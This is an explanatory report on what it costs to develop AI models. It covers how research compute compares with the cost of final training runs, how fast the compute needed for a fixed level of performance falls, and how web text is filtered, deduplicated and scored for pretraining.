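- Smaller models took about 63% of the compute for BLOOM, which gives a ratio of about 2.7.
- The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- An estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole gives one unit of experimentation for every two of training. That is a ratio of 1.5, but "training" there includes some tuning and retraining.

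The upper limit of 4 is based on the judgement that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run. For GPT-4, the team estimates hardware costs of about $40 million for the final run, including energy, and $90 million for all of development.

### Staff

The same study estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It took the list of contributors to each model, assumed what share of their working time each person spent on it, and multiplied by typical pay and the length of the project. For most contributors, it assumed a median of 20% of full-time work, with a range from 5% to 80%. Median annual pay, including equity and overheads, was $330,000.

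On these assumptions, research and engineering staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share drops to 19–33%. GPT-4 is one of the four models, so its $90 million hardware cost implies a total development cost of roughly $140 million to $190 million, about four times the price of the final run.

Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share of cost, at 49%, which Cottier and colleagues consider unusual. Google's use of its own chips lowers the hardware cost, and the model has 941 listed contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4, though many of the 941 probably did little work on it. Cottier and colleagues caution against applying these shares to later models.

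Recent accounts suggest that the largest companies now spend more on compute than on staff. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay. This was about 15% of its combined spending on personnel and compute. The percentage is not directly comparable with the 29–49%, because it includes salespeople as well as researchers, and computing for customers as well as for research.

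### How much research compute goes into final runs

Later evidence from company accounts gives a much smaller share for the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.

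It then estimated that the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced between roughly spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI assumed that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges gives about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion, so the share could be well above or below a tenth. The investor documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over one year instead of two, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%.

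Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those amounts with the estimated price of each company's final runs. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year, and an estimated 22.6% of it went into final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, with an estimated 12.3% going into final runs.

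MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%. That figure understates the share for its other models, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

The table converts all these estimates to the same form, dividing the larger amount by the amount for the final run.

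| Developer or model | What the larger amount covers | Multiple of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Developers' estimate of total cost | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Hardware for all of development | 2.3 |
| BLOOM | Compute for all model sizes | 2.7 |
| MiniMax | One year of research compute | 4.4 |
| DBRX | Total cost, including downtime | 5 |
| Z.ai | One year of research compute | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | One year of research compute | 10.4 |

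The multiples for whole companies are higher partly because they include work that contributed to no released model. Timing also raises them, because Denain and Wu matched each year's spending with models released a quarter later, while some experiments serve models released after that. When budgets grow quickly, this early work makes up a large part of the total. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

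Denain and Wu add that their percentages are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs. The final run therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

A multiple of 2.2 puts the cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $12 million, the DBRX multiple puts it at $28 million, and OpenAI's puts it at $58 million. DeepSeek has not published the information needed to choose between them. Even the highest estimate is well below the cost of a large American developer's research programme, so DeepSeek-V3 may have been cheap whichever multiple is right.

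### Why a company's compute bill is larger still

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's has grown threefold a year, according to You. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. These amounts include inference, which is running finished models for customers, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of training unless one can separate the two.

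Epoch AI has estimated how three companies split their compute spending between research and inference. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took about 60% of the total. The share was 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, which had few paying customers for its computing. The Anthropic estimates rest on press reports of the company's projections, while those for the other two come from stock exchange filings.

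If Anthropic's 2025 split still held in the third quarter of 2026, research would account for about $5.9 billion of the $9.9 billion that Dina reports. If a tenth of the research spending went into final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, those runs would have cost about $600 million in the quarter. Both assumptions are guesses, but the calculation shows how a company with a $40 billion annual compute bill can release leading models whose final runs cost under $100 million each.

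A developer's spending also depends on the price of compute. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. Its compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of revenue in one quarter, partly because each chip-hour cost more.

Some research computing now goes to coding agents that write and run code for experiments, rather than to training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Estimates of the cost of a training run don't include this use.

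### What the data costs

Cottier and colleagues left the cost of acquiring training data out of their estimates, and DeepSeek's table includes only chip-hours. Some data costs can be calculated from the size of the job. Running a trained model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The examples below use that rule with the prices from the $250 model. The quantities and the expert's wage are invented.

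| Item | Assumed job | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A 100-million-parameter classifier reads 150 trillion tokens | $62,500 |
| Rewriting | An 8-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens | $133,000 |
| Ablation runs | 100 trial datasets, each used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens | $1.2 million |
| Human experts | 10,000 tasks at five hours each and $100 an hour | $5 million |

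Filtering is cheap as long as the classifier is small, because the classifier has to process all the text in the pool, including the text it rejects. One with a billion parameters would cost ten times as much, or $625,000.

Rewriting costs more per token kept. Writing the trillion tokens costs $133,000, ignoring the cost of reading the source text. This assumes that the model uses only 10% of a chip's speed, since generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. The $133,000 is about eleven times the cost of training a 1-billion-parameter model on those tokens once, but only about a tenth of the cost for a 100-billion-parameter model. The same synthetic text can therefore be extravagant for one small model but a minor expense for a large one, or for a developer that trains many models on it.

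Synthetic data may become a major expense in its own right. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI development, projects that a leading company will devote 20% of its compute to generating training data and 35% to research experiments. No company has confirmed such a split.

The cost of human work is harder to estimate. *Generative AI in Academic Writing* points out that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits the people who annotated its data, which is rare. The $5.576 million covers only chip rental, not their pay. In the invented example, 10,000 expert tasks cost almost as much as DeepSeek's whole run.

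Data licences differ from the other items because the fee need not depend on how much computing the developer does. A publisher may charge the same for its archive whether the buyer trains one model on it or ten. The developer chooses how to divide that fee among its models, and if it quotes only chip-hours, it leaves the fee out.

### How expensive research produces a cheap run

A low training price can leave out high spending on curation, mainly because it does not include ablation runs. Researchers cannot tell how well a model will learn from a dataset by reading it, so they train small models on many versions and use the best version in the final run. The published price covers only that final run, which costs less when these tests find better data.

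Suppose a run on ordinary data costs F, curation has a compute multiplier of m, and finding and preparing the curated data costs R. After n runs, the developer has saved money if

n × F × (1 − 1/m) > R

If a run costs $10 million without curation (F), curation halves that cost (m = 2), and the data research costs $16 million (R), the first model costs $21 million in total, more than twice what it would have cost without curation. The developer saves money overall only from the fourth model on. If F were $500 million, the same research would save $250 million on the first run, more than fifteen times its cost. Developers with the largest runs therefore have the strongest reason to spend heavily on data research, provided that the multiplier holds at that size.

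Someone else may also have paid for the research. A team that downloads a published corpus such as FineWeb-Edu benefits from its makers' experiments without paying for them. A team can also train on a stronger model's output, as DeepSeek did with its own R1 series. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with Claude, extracting more than 13 million exchanges.

If followers can save on research in this way, final runs should use a larger share of their research compute than at the companies they follow. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not clearly do so. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, as it comes from three companies, each with wide margins of error.

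## How fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls

A developer that follows others also saves on the final run, because matching an old result gets cheaper every year. Researchers measure how fast by choosing a score on a test and tracking the least compute or money anyone has needed to reach it. The compute needed falls with better algorithms and, if the test allows it, better data. The money needed also falls with cheaper chips and code that makes fuller use of them.

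### Image classification with a fixed training set

AlexNet is a neural network that won a prominent image recognition contest in 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) reimplemented popular open-source networks and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which is a fall of about 1.7 times a year. Some of the gain came from making fewer passes over the photographs and some from using fewer operations per pass. The size of the gain also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

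Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula in which performance depends on both compute and year of publication. By comparing the two effects, they estimated that algorithmic progress helps as much as a doubling of compute about every nine months, or a 2.5-fold increase each year. They call this consistent with the older estimate, but over seven years it would compound to a factor of about 670 instead of 44. They suggest that their method captures improvements the older one may miss, such as faster software libraries for running networks on graphics chips.

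These rates leave out gains from data. ImageNet comes with its own training images, so researchers who compete on it train their models on the same photographs, and the results would not reflect a better way of choosing training images. The rates also describe classifiers and should not be applied to image generators.

### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $40

The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a similar record for language, except that here the training data could change. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. According to Andrej Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Karpathy, an OpenAI founder, later wrote nanochat, a short open program for training small language models. In January 2026 nanochat beat GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, which together rent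 for about $24 an hour. That run cost $73, nearly 600 times less, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

The test is CORE, a single score computed from 22 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, on which GPT-2 gets 0.2565. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how the time to beat that score has fallen since:

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
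| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers in most of the network |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as much text per training step |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Code changes found by an AI agent |

A guide to the program, programmerraja's *Nanochat*, gives a later record of 1.65 hours. At $24 an hour, that run costs about $40, about 1,100 times less than GPT-2 did. The guide's own figure of about $48 is the price of two hours.

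The largest improvement came when Karpathy replaced FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a corpus from Nvidia, which cut training time by 27%. All the other changes made as training time fell from 3.04 to 1.65 hours had about the same effect combined. Karpathy had already tried three other curated corpora, FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo's data, but none had helped.

The 27% is approximate. Karpathy ran the new recipe seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with three below GPT-2's. Their average was barely above GPT-2's score, while the previous record beat it by a wider margin in its one reported run. Some of the time saved may therefore come from training a slightly weaker model.

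### Splitting the saving

The saving up to January 2026 is the product of three factors: cheaper chips, fuller use of them and less compute. The estimates below assume that GPT-2 processed 100 billion tokens and that an H100 has the peak speed used for the $250 model.

| Quantity | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 |
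| Utilisation | 11% | 49% | 4.5 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |

The first factor is fairly reliable. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain from chips at a factor of about 10, but the calculation uses twice the H100's ordinary 16-bit speed.

The other two factors depend on GPT-2's token count, which is uncertain. Gundlach takes the figure of 100 billion tokens from Karpathy and thinks the number of passes over the data could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. A utilisation of 11% also looks low. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to a post on algorithmic progress, argues that utilisation in large training runs has varied by less than a factor of two over six years. If GPT-2 ran at half nanochat's utilisation, it would have processed about 220 billion tokens. The factors would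 then be 2 for utilisation and 46 for compute, and their product would be unchanged.

The reduction in compute came from changes to both the network and the data. The post that drew that reply, Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests splitting the whole saving into factors of 6 from hardware, 2.5 from code, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Byrnes offers these numbers as a plausibility check and did not measure them.

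An intermediate result helps limit how much of the saving can be attributed to data. In 2024 Karpathy matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, for $672. Both that run and nanochat's January 2026 run used FineWeb-Edu, so the further fall to $73 did not come from a new dataset. After adjusting for cheaper chip rental, the cost fell about eightfold between the two runs. The whole saving since 2019, excluding chips, is about 93-fold, which leaves a factor of about 12 for data, code and algorithms between 2019 and 2024. Byrnes's factor of 8 for data is possible only if code and algorithms improved very little in those five years. This limit is approximate because the two runs used different tests.

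Gundlach's estimate for data over the same period is a factor of about 3, because the 2024 run needed fewer than 30 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Even that gain comes partly from using data better, since OpenAI probably made about ten passes over a small corpus, while the replication made one pass over a larger one. Gundlach also suspects that FineWeb-Edu is unusually similar to the HellaSwag benchmark, in which case part of the gain would come from a smaller gap between the training data and the target.

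A related competition fixes both the chips and the dataset. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss on FineWeb as quickly as they can on eight H100s. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of this came from using less compute, with only a factor of 1.1 from running the chips more efficiently. METR attributes a factor of about 21 to changes it rates as shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting.

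The contestants' 31-fold gain in 22 months is much larger than nanochat's eightfold gain over a similar period. Karpathy took many ideas from the competition, but some failed on nanochat's larger model. Contests like this show how much a team can gain by tuning one small run, but they probably overstate how much the same effort would save on a large one.

The compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 21 to 46 over seven years, or 1.5 to 1.7 a year. METR cites separate analyses in which Gundlach and Parker Whitfill estimate a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. The dollar cost fell faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year, because chips got cheaper and code used them more efficiently.

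### Fitting a rate to many language models

Most forecasts use a higher rate of about 3 times a year, which comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models with published losses on three standard text collections and known sizes, dated between 2012 and 2023. They then added time to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. In their version, a model with N parameters and D training tokens, published in year Y, performs as if it had

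effective parameters = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

effective tokens = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a reference year and the fit determines the growth rates n and d. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. For example, if progress doubled effective parameters every 16 months and effective tokens every 16 months, it would double effective compute every eight. The two rates absorb every improvement over time other than size. They include better training data to the extent that it helps a model predict text like that in the three collections.

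The team estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, or from a factor of 64 a year to a factor of 1.5. It is so wide partly because it pools many versions of the formula. The team's preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3, and an earlier edition of the paper gave an overall interval of 5 to 14 months.

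Halving at this pace from 2014 to 2023 compounds to a 22,000-fold gain. That total is an extrapolation, because researchers in 2014 did not train language models with enough compute for a direct comparison. Ho and colleagues warn that they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain that 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small networks with and without individual improvements and found that the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined. They estimated from other papers that the changes they had not tested would give less than another factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

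They attribute most of the difference to changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. In their experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the gain from this move is a factor of 352. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between parameters and tokens adds a factor of 3.7, and all the changes together give a factor of 3,360. These totals leave out better data, because the team considered the published estimates of its effect, which go up to a factor of 3, too uncertain.

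The exact totals deserve little weight, since the experiments used networks with fewer than 30 million parameters. The growing advantage of transformers matters more, because it can make a single past invention look like continuing progress. If transformers were 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025, algorithms measured against LSTMs would seem to have improved another tenfold in those seven years, even if nobody had changed the transformer. That would be about 1.4 times a year. Byrnes makes this argument against the eight-month figure.

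It also helps explain why the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7 a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and the models that now match it are small. A factor of 3 a year therefore reasonably describes how the leading models improved up to 2023 as they grew, but someone training a small model should expect a lower rate.

### Comparing models across many benchmarks

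Loss on a fixed collection of text is a poor guide to how well a modern model writes code or solves problems, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty h and a slope s, and chose the values that best fit

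score = σ(s(c − h))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, the overlaps put old and new models on one scale even if they have no test in common.

The team then related capability to training compute C:

c = k ln C + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the training method, including the data. The team estimated k by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same method, and got an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

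The range around that estimate is 1 to 50, mostly because of uncertainty in k, which is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, of four models each. The first Llama family implies a fall of 5 times a year, Llama 2 implies 4 and Llama 3.1 implies 20. The team distrusts the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Estimating k from all models with known compute instead gives 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the calculation counts some of the benefit of better methods as a benefit of compute.

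The difference between 3 and 6 times a year is therefore well within the uncertainty. A higher number is also to be expected from the newer study because it counts post-training, which the 2024 study left out, and covers the period in which reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models reach a given score with less training compute partly by using more compute on each answer, so the fall in training compute overstates the fall in total cost for a developer with many users.

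### The dispute over catching up

A more direct method needs no formula for how compute improves performance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applies it to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper takes scores from an index of ten benchmarks and sets a threshold every five points. For each threshold, the analysis picks out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that threshold.

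The median rate across thresholds was 16-fold a year. An average with weights chosen by judgement was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. At these rates, the compute needed for a given score would halve every two to three months.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasoned before answering and used many more tokens per answer.

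The slopes vary widely between thresholds, from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. Critics of the analysis blamed inefficient reference models, especially Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute. When such a model is the first to reach a threshold, the next efficient model appears to show enormous progress. Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

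The two models account for less of the result than they first seemed to. Without them, the weighted average falls from 57 to 44 and the median stays at 16. At thresholds of 30, 35 and 40 points, which neither model affects, the rates are between 16 and 26. The main critic accepted that the two models did not drive the result, but noted that a drop from 57 to 44 was large for the removal of so few data points. The median is the safer number because the average is so sensitive to a few data points.

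The method also picks the model with the lowest compute at each step, so an underestimate of compute can set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks or trained them on text that contains the answers. Many proprietary models are missing because nobody has a good estimate of their compute, and including an efficient early one would reduce the apparent progress afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar calculation, with a median of about 10 times a year and a range from 2 to 400, which Ho and colleagues consider less reliable than their main estimate.

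Followers could plausibly catch up quickly even if the leading developers improve more slowly. Unlike the first developer to reach a score, a follower knows that the result is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train on a stronger model's output. Combining a rate of 16 times a year with growth in compute is therefore not a sound way to predict how quickly the best models will improve.

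MIRI's overall estimate is that the compute needed to catch up falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The analysis's author and the critic made similar predictions about how much less compute a developer would need by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025. The author predicted a 20-fold fall, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

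## Filtering and deduplicating web text

A developer trying to match an older model cheaply can often start by downloading better training text. Most open corpora begin with the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected more than 300 billion web pages and adds 3–5 billion a month. The pages archived before 2023 contain about 240 trillion tokens. At the prices used for the $250 model, training even a one-billion-parameter model on them once would cost about $3 million, much of it spent on menus, spam and duplicate text.

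The steps below use an imaginary gardening-site page on how to store rainwater as an example. A menu, a cookie notice and several adverts surround the article, and other sites have copied the article.

### Extracting the text

Common Crawl stores each page's HTML and a plain-text version. The plain text still contains menus and other boilerplate, so most newer pipelines extract their own text from the HTML. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) first checked each page's address against a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, mostly fraudulent or adult sites. They then extracted the main content with a program called trafilatura, which should keep the article on the gardening page and drop the menu and adverts.

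*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit of careful extraction by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens and varying only the extraction method. It compared their scores on CORE, a test that nanochat also uses, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's own plain text scored 20.7, compared with 24.5 using trafilatura and 24.1 using resiliparse, which runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

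Extraction programs also differ in how much good text they keep. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared two of them on 13 Common Crawl snapshots for *Nemotron-CC*, a corpus from Nvidia. A quality classifier rated 80 billion tokens highly when the text was extracted with trafilatura, and 104 billion when it was extracted with jusText.

### Language and simple rules

A small classifier then identifies the language from short sequences of characters. For RefinedWeb, Penedo's team dropped pages whose best language score was below 0.65 and pages in languages other than English. After this step, 48% of the original pages remained, and most of the losses were due to language.

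Fixed rules then filter out spam and broken pages by rejecting any page with heavy repetition, an unusual length or too many symbols per word. Other rules delete individual lines, such as a count of a post's likes. In RefinedWeb, the rules removed about half of the remaining pages, leaving 23% of the original ones.

Penedo later led the work on FineWeb at Hugging Face, and the team chose its filtering rules by experiment. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on each version of the data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. Most tests of filtering rules used about 28 billion tokens per model. The project trained more than 70 models and used about 80,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $240,000 at $3 an hour.

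To find candidate rules, the team compared a better and a worse version of the same snapshot on more than 50 statistics. This produced 16 possible thresholds, and the team kept three. The three rules remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The team rejected an older rule from C4 that deletes every line without final punctuation. It helped more than any other single C4 rule but removed about 30% of the tokens.

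*FLUX* (2026) separately measures what rules contribute, using models with 530 million parameters trained on 10.6 billion tokens. With only address and language filters, 42.4 billion tokens remained after deduplication, and the model trained on this data scored 41.8 on average. The rules from FineWeb and from DataComp-LM each left slightly under 25 billion tokens and raised the score to about 44.4.

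Most of these rules judge whole pages, so they can discard a good article because of the clutter around it. The FLUX pipeline keeps about 10% more text than either of the other two and still gets a higher score. Su and colleagues found that conventional rules remove 18% of the text that a quality classifier rates highly, so they apply the rules only to text with lower ratings. Some developers now train models to clean pages line by line. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes such a filter, which removes adverts and navigation bars that earlier steps missed.

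### Finding near-copies with MinHash

Copies of the rainwater article may differ by a few words, so searching for identical pages would miss them. Comparing every pair of pages is impractical, because 200 billion pages form about 2 × 10²² pairs. MinHash avoids this by reducing each page to a short list of numbers that similar pages are likely to share.

The method first splits a page into overlapping sequences of words. The similarity of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

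s = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose page A consists of "the pump filters rain water for the garden" and page B is identical except that it ends with "house". Each page has seven two-word sequences. The pages share six and have eight different ones in total, so s is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

A hash function assigns each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. MinHash applies several such functions to a page's sequences and keeps only the smallest number from each function. The numbers below are invented.

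| Sequence | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the pump | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| pump filters | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| filters rain | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| rain water | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| water for | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| for the | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| the garden (A only) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| the house (B only) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Smallest for A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Smallest for B** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

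The two pages match on three of the four hash functions. They match on a given function whenever the smallest number across both pages belongs to a shared sequence. Six of the eight sequences are shared, so the chance of a match is 6 in 8, which equals the similarity. With enough hash functions, the fraction of matches therefore estimates the similarity without comparing the full texts.

FineWeb uses five-word sequences and 112 hash functions, divided into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. A computer can find such pairs by sorting pages by the contents of each group, so it never has to compare unrelated pages. The chance of catching a pair with similarity s is

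P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that two pages are matched as duplicates is 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. The pipeline then links the matched pairs into clusters and keeps one random page from each.

In RefinedWeb, deduplication removed roughly half of the text that had passed the filtering rules, leaving a little over a tenth of the original pages. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports the gain from each step separately. Filtering alone made web text as good as The Pile, and deduplication then made it better than every other corpus in the comparison.

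The choice of deduplication method seems to matter less. Li and colleagues compared a pipeline based on MinHash with one based on a faster Bloom filter, and the resulting models scored within 0.2 CORE points of each other. MinHash on whole pages can miss a paragraph that appears in many otherwise different pages, so some pipelines also search for repeated passages. The method in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) accounts for how often a passage recurs and how long it is.

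### When removing duplicates hurts

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. Models trained on 350 billion tokens of the remaining text did only slightly better than models trained on text with no duplicates removed.

To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from 2013. It trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived and another on 171 billion tokens from the discarded text, after removing duplicates within that snapshot. The discarded text produced the better model. The surviving text had more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

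A likely explanation is that good pages stay online longer. If the rainwater article was still online in 2023, the procedure kept the 2023 copy and deleted the one from 2013. A spam page that soon vanished had no later copy, so the procedure kept the early one. Each page therefore counts once, however long it stayed online, which gives short-lived junk a larger share of the corpus.

Penedo and colleagues got better results by removing duplicates only within each snapshot. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them matched models trained on RefinedWeb. They suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm.

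Global deduplication can still work in some pipelines. Su and colleagues deduplicate Nemotron-CC globally and then sort the remaining text by quality, and a model trained on their full corpus scores about the same on MMLU as one trained on DataComp-LM's. A later quality filter can presumably remove the junk that global deduplication leaves behind.

### Two kinds of quality classifier

Developers can use rules to check that the rainwater article is ordinary prose, but not whether it explains anything. To judge that, they train a classifier on examples of good and bad text.

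To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it would not simply favour technical papers. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, used it to score all of FineWeb, and kept the pages with a rounded score of at least 3. Scoring 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 hours, or $18,000 at $3 an hour. The cost per token was nearly three times that of the earlier filtering example.

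The classifier removed a far larger share of the text it received than either of the two steps before it:

| Step in FineWeb | Tokens left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, language and basic rules | 36 trillion | |
| Deduplication within snapshots | 20 trillion | 44% |
| Further rules | 15 trillion | 25% |
| Educational classifier | 1.3 trillion | 91% |

In a test with 350 billion training tokens, training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb, the larger dataset it was filtered from, raised the model's MMLU score from 33% to 37%. Its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion, which gives a compute multiplier of about 8 at this accuracy.

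Li and colleagues used fastText, a much simpler program that scores a text by the words and short phrases in it. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were examples of good answers, taken from a collection of instructions with responses and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They then scored every page with it and kept the top 10%. Either classifier might keep a clear how-to article on collecting rainwater but would probably reject a page listing water butts for sale.

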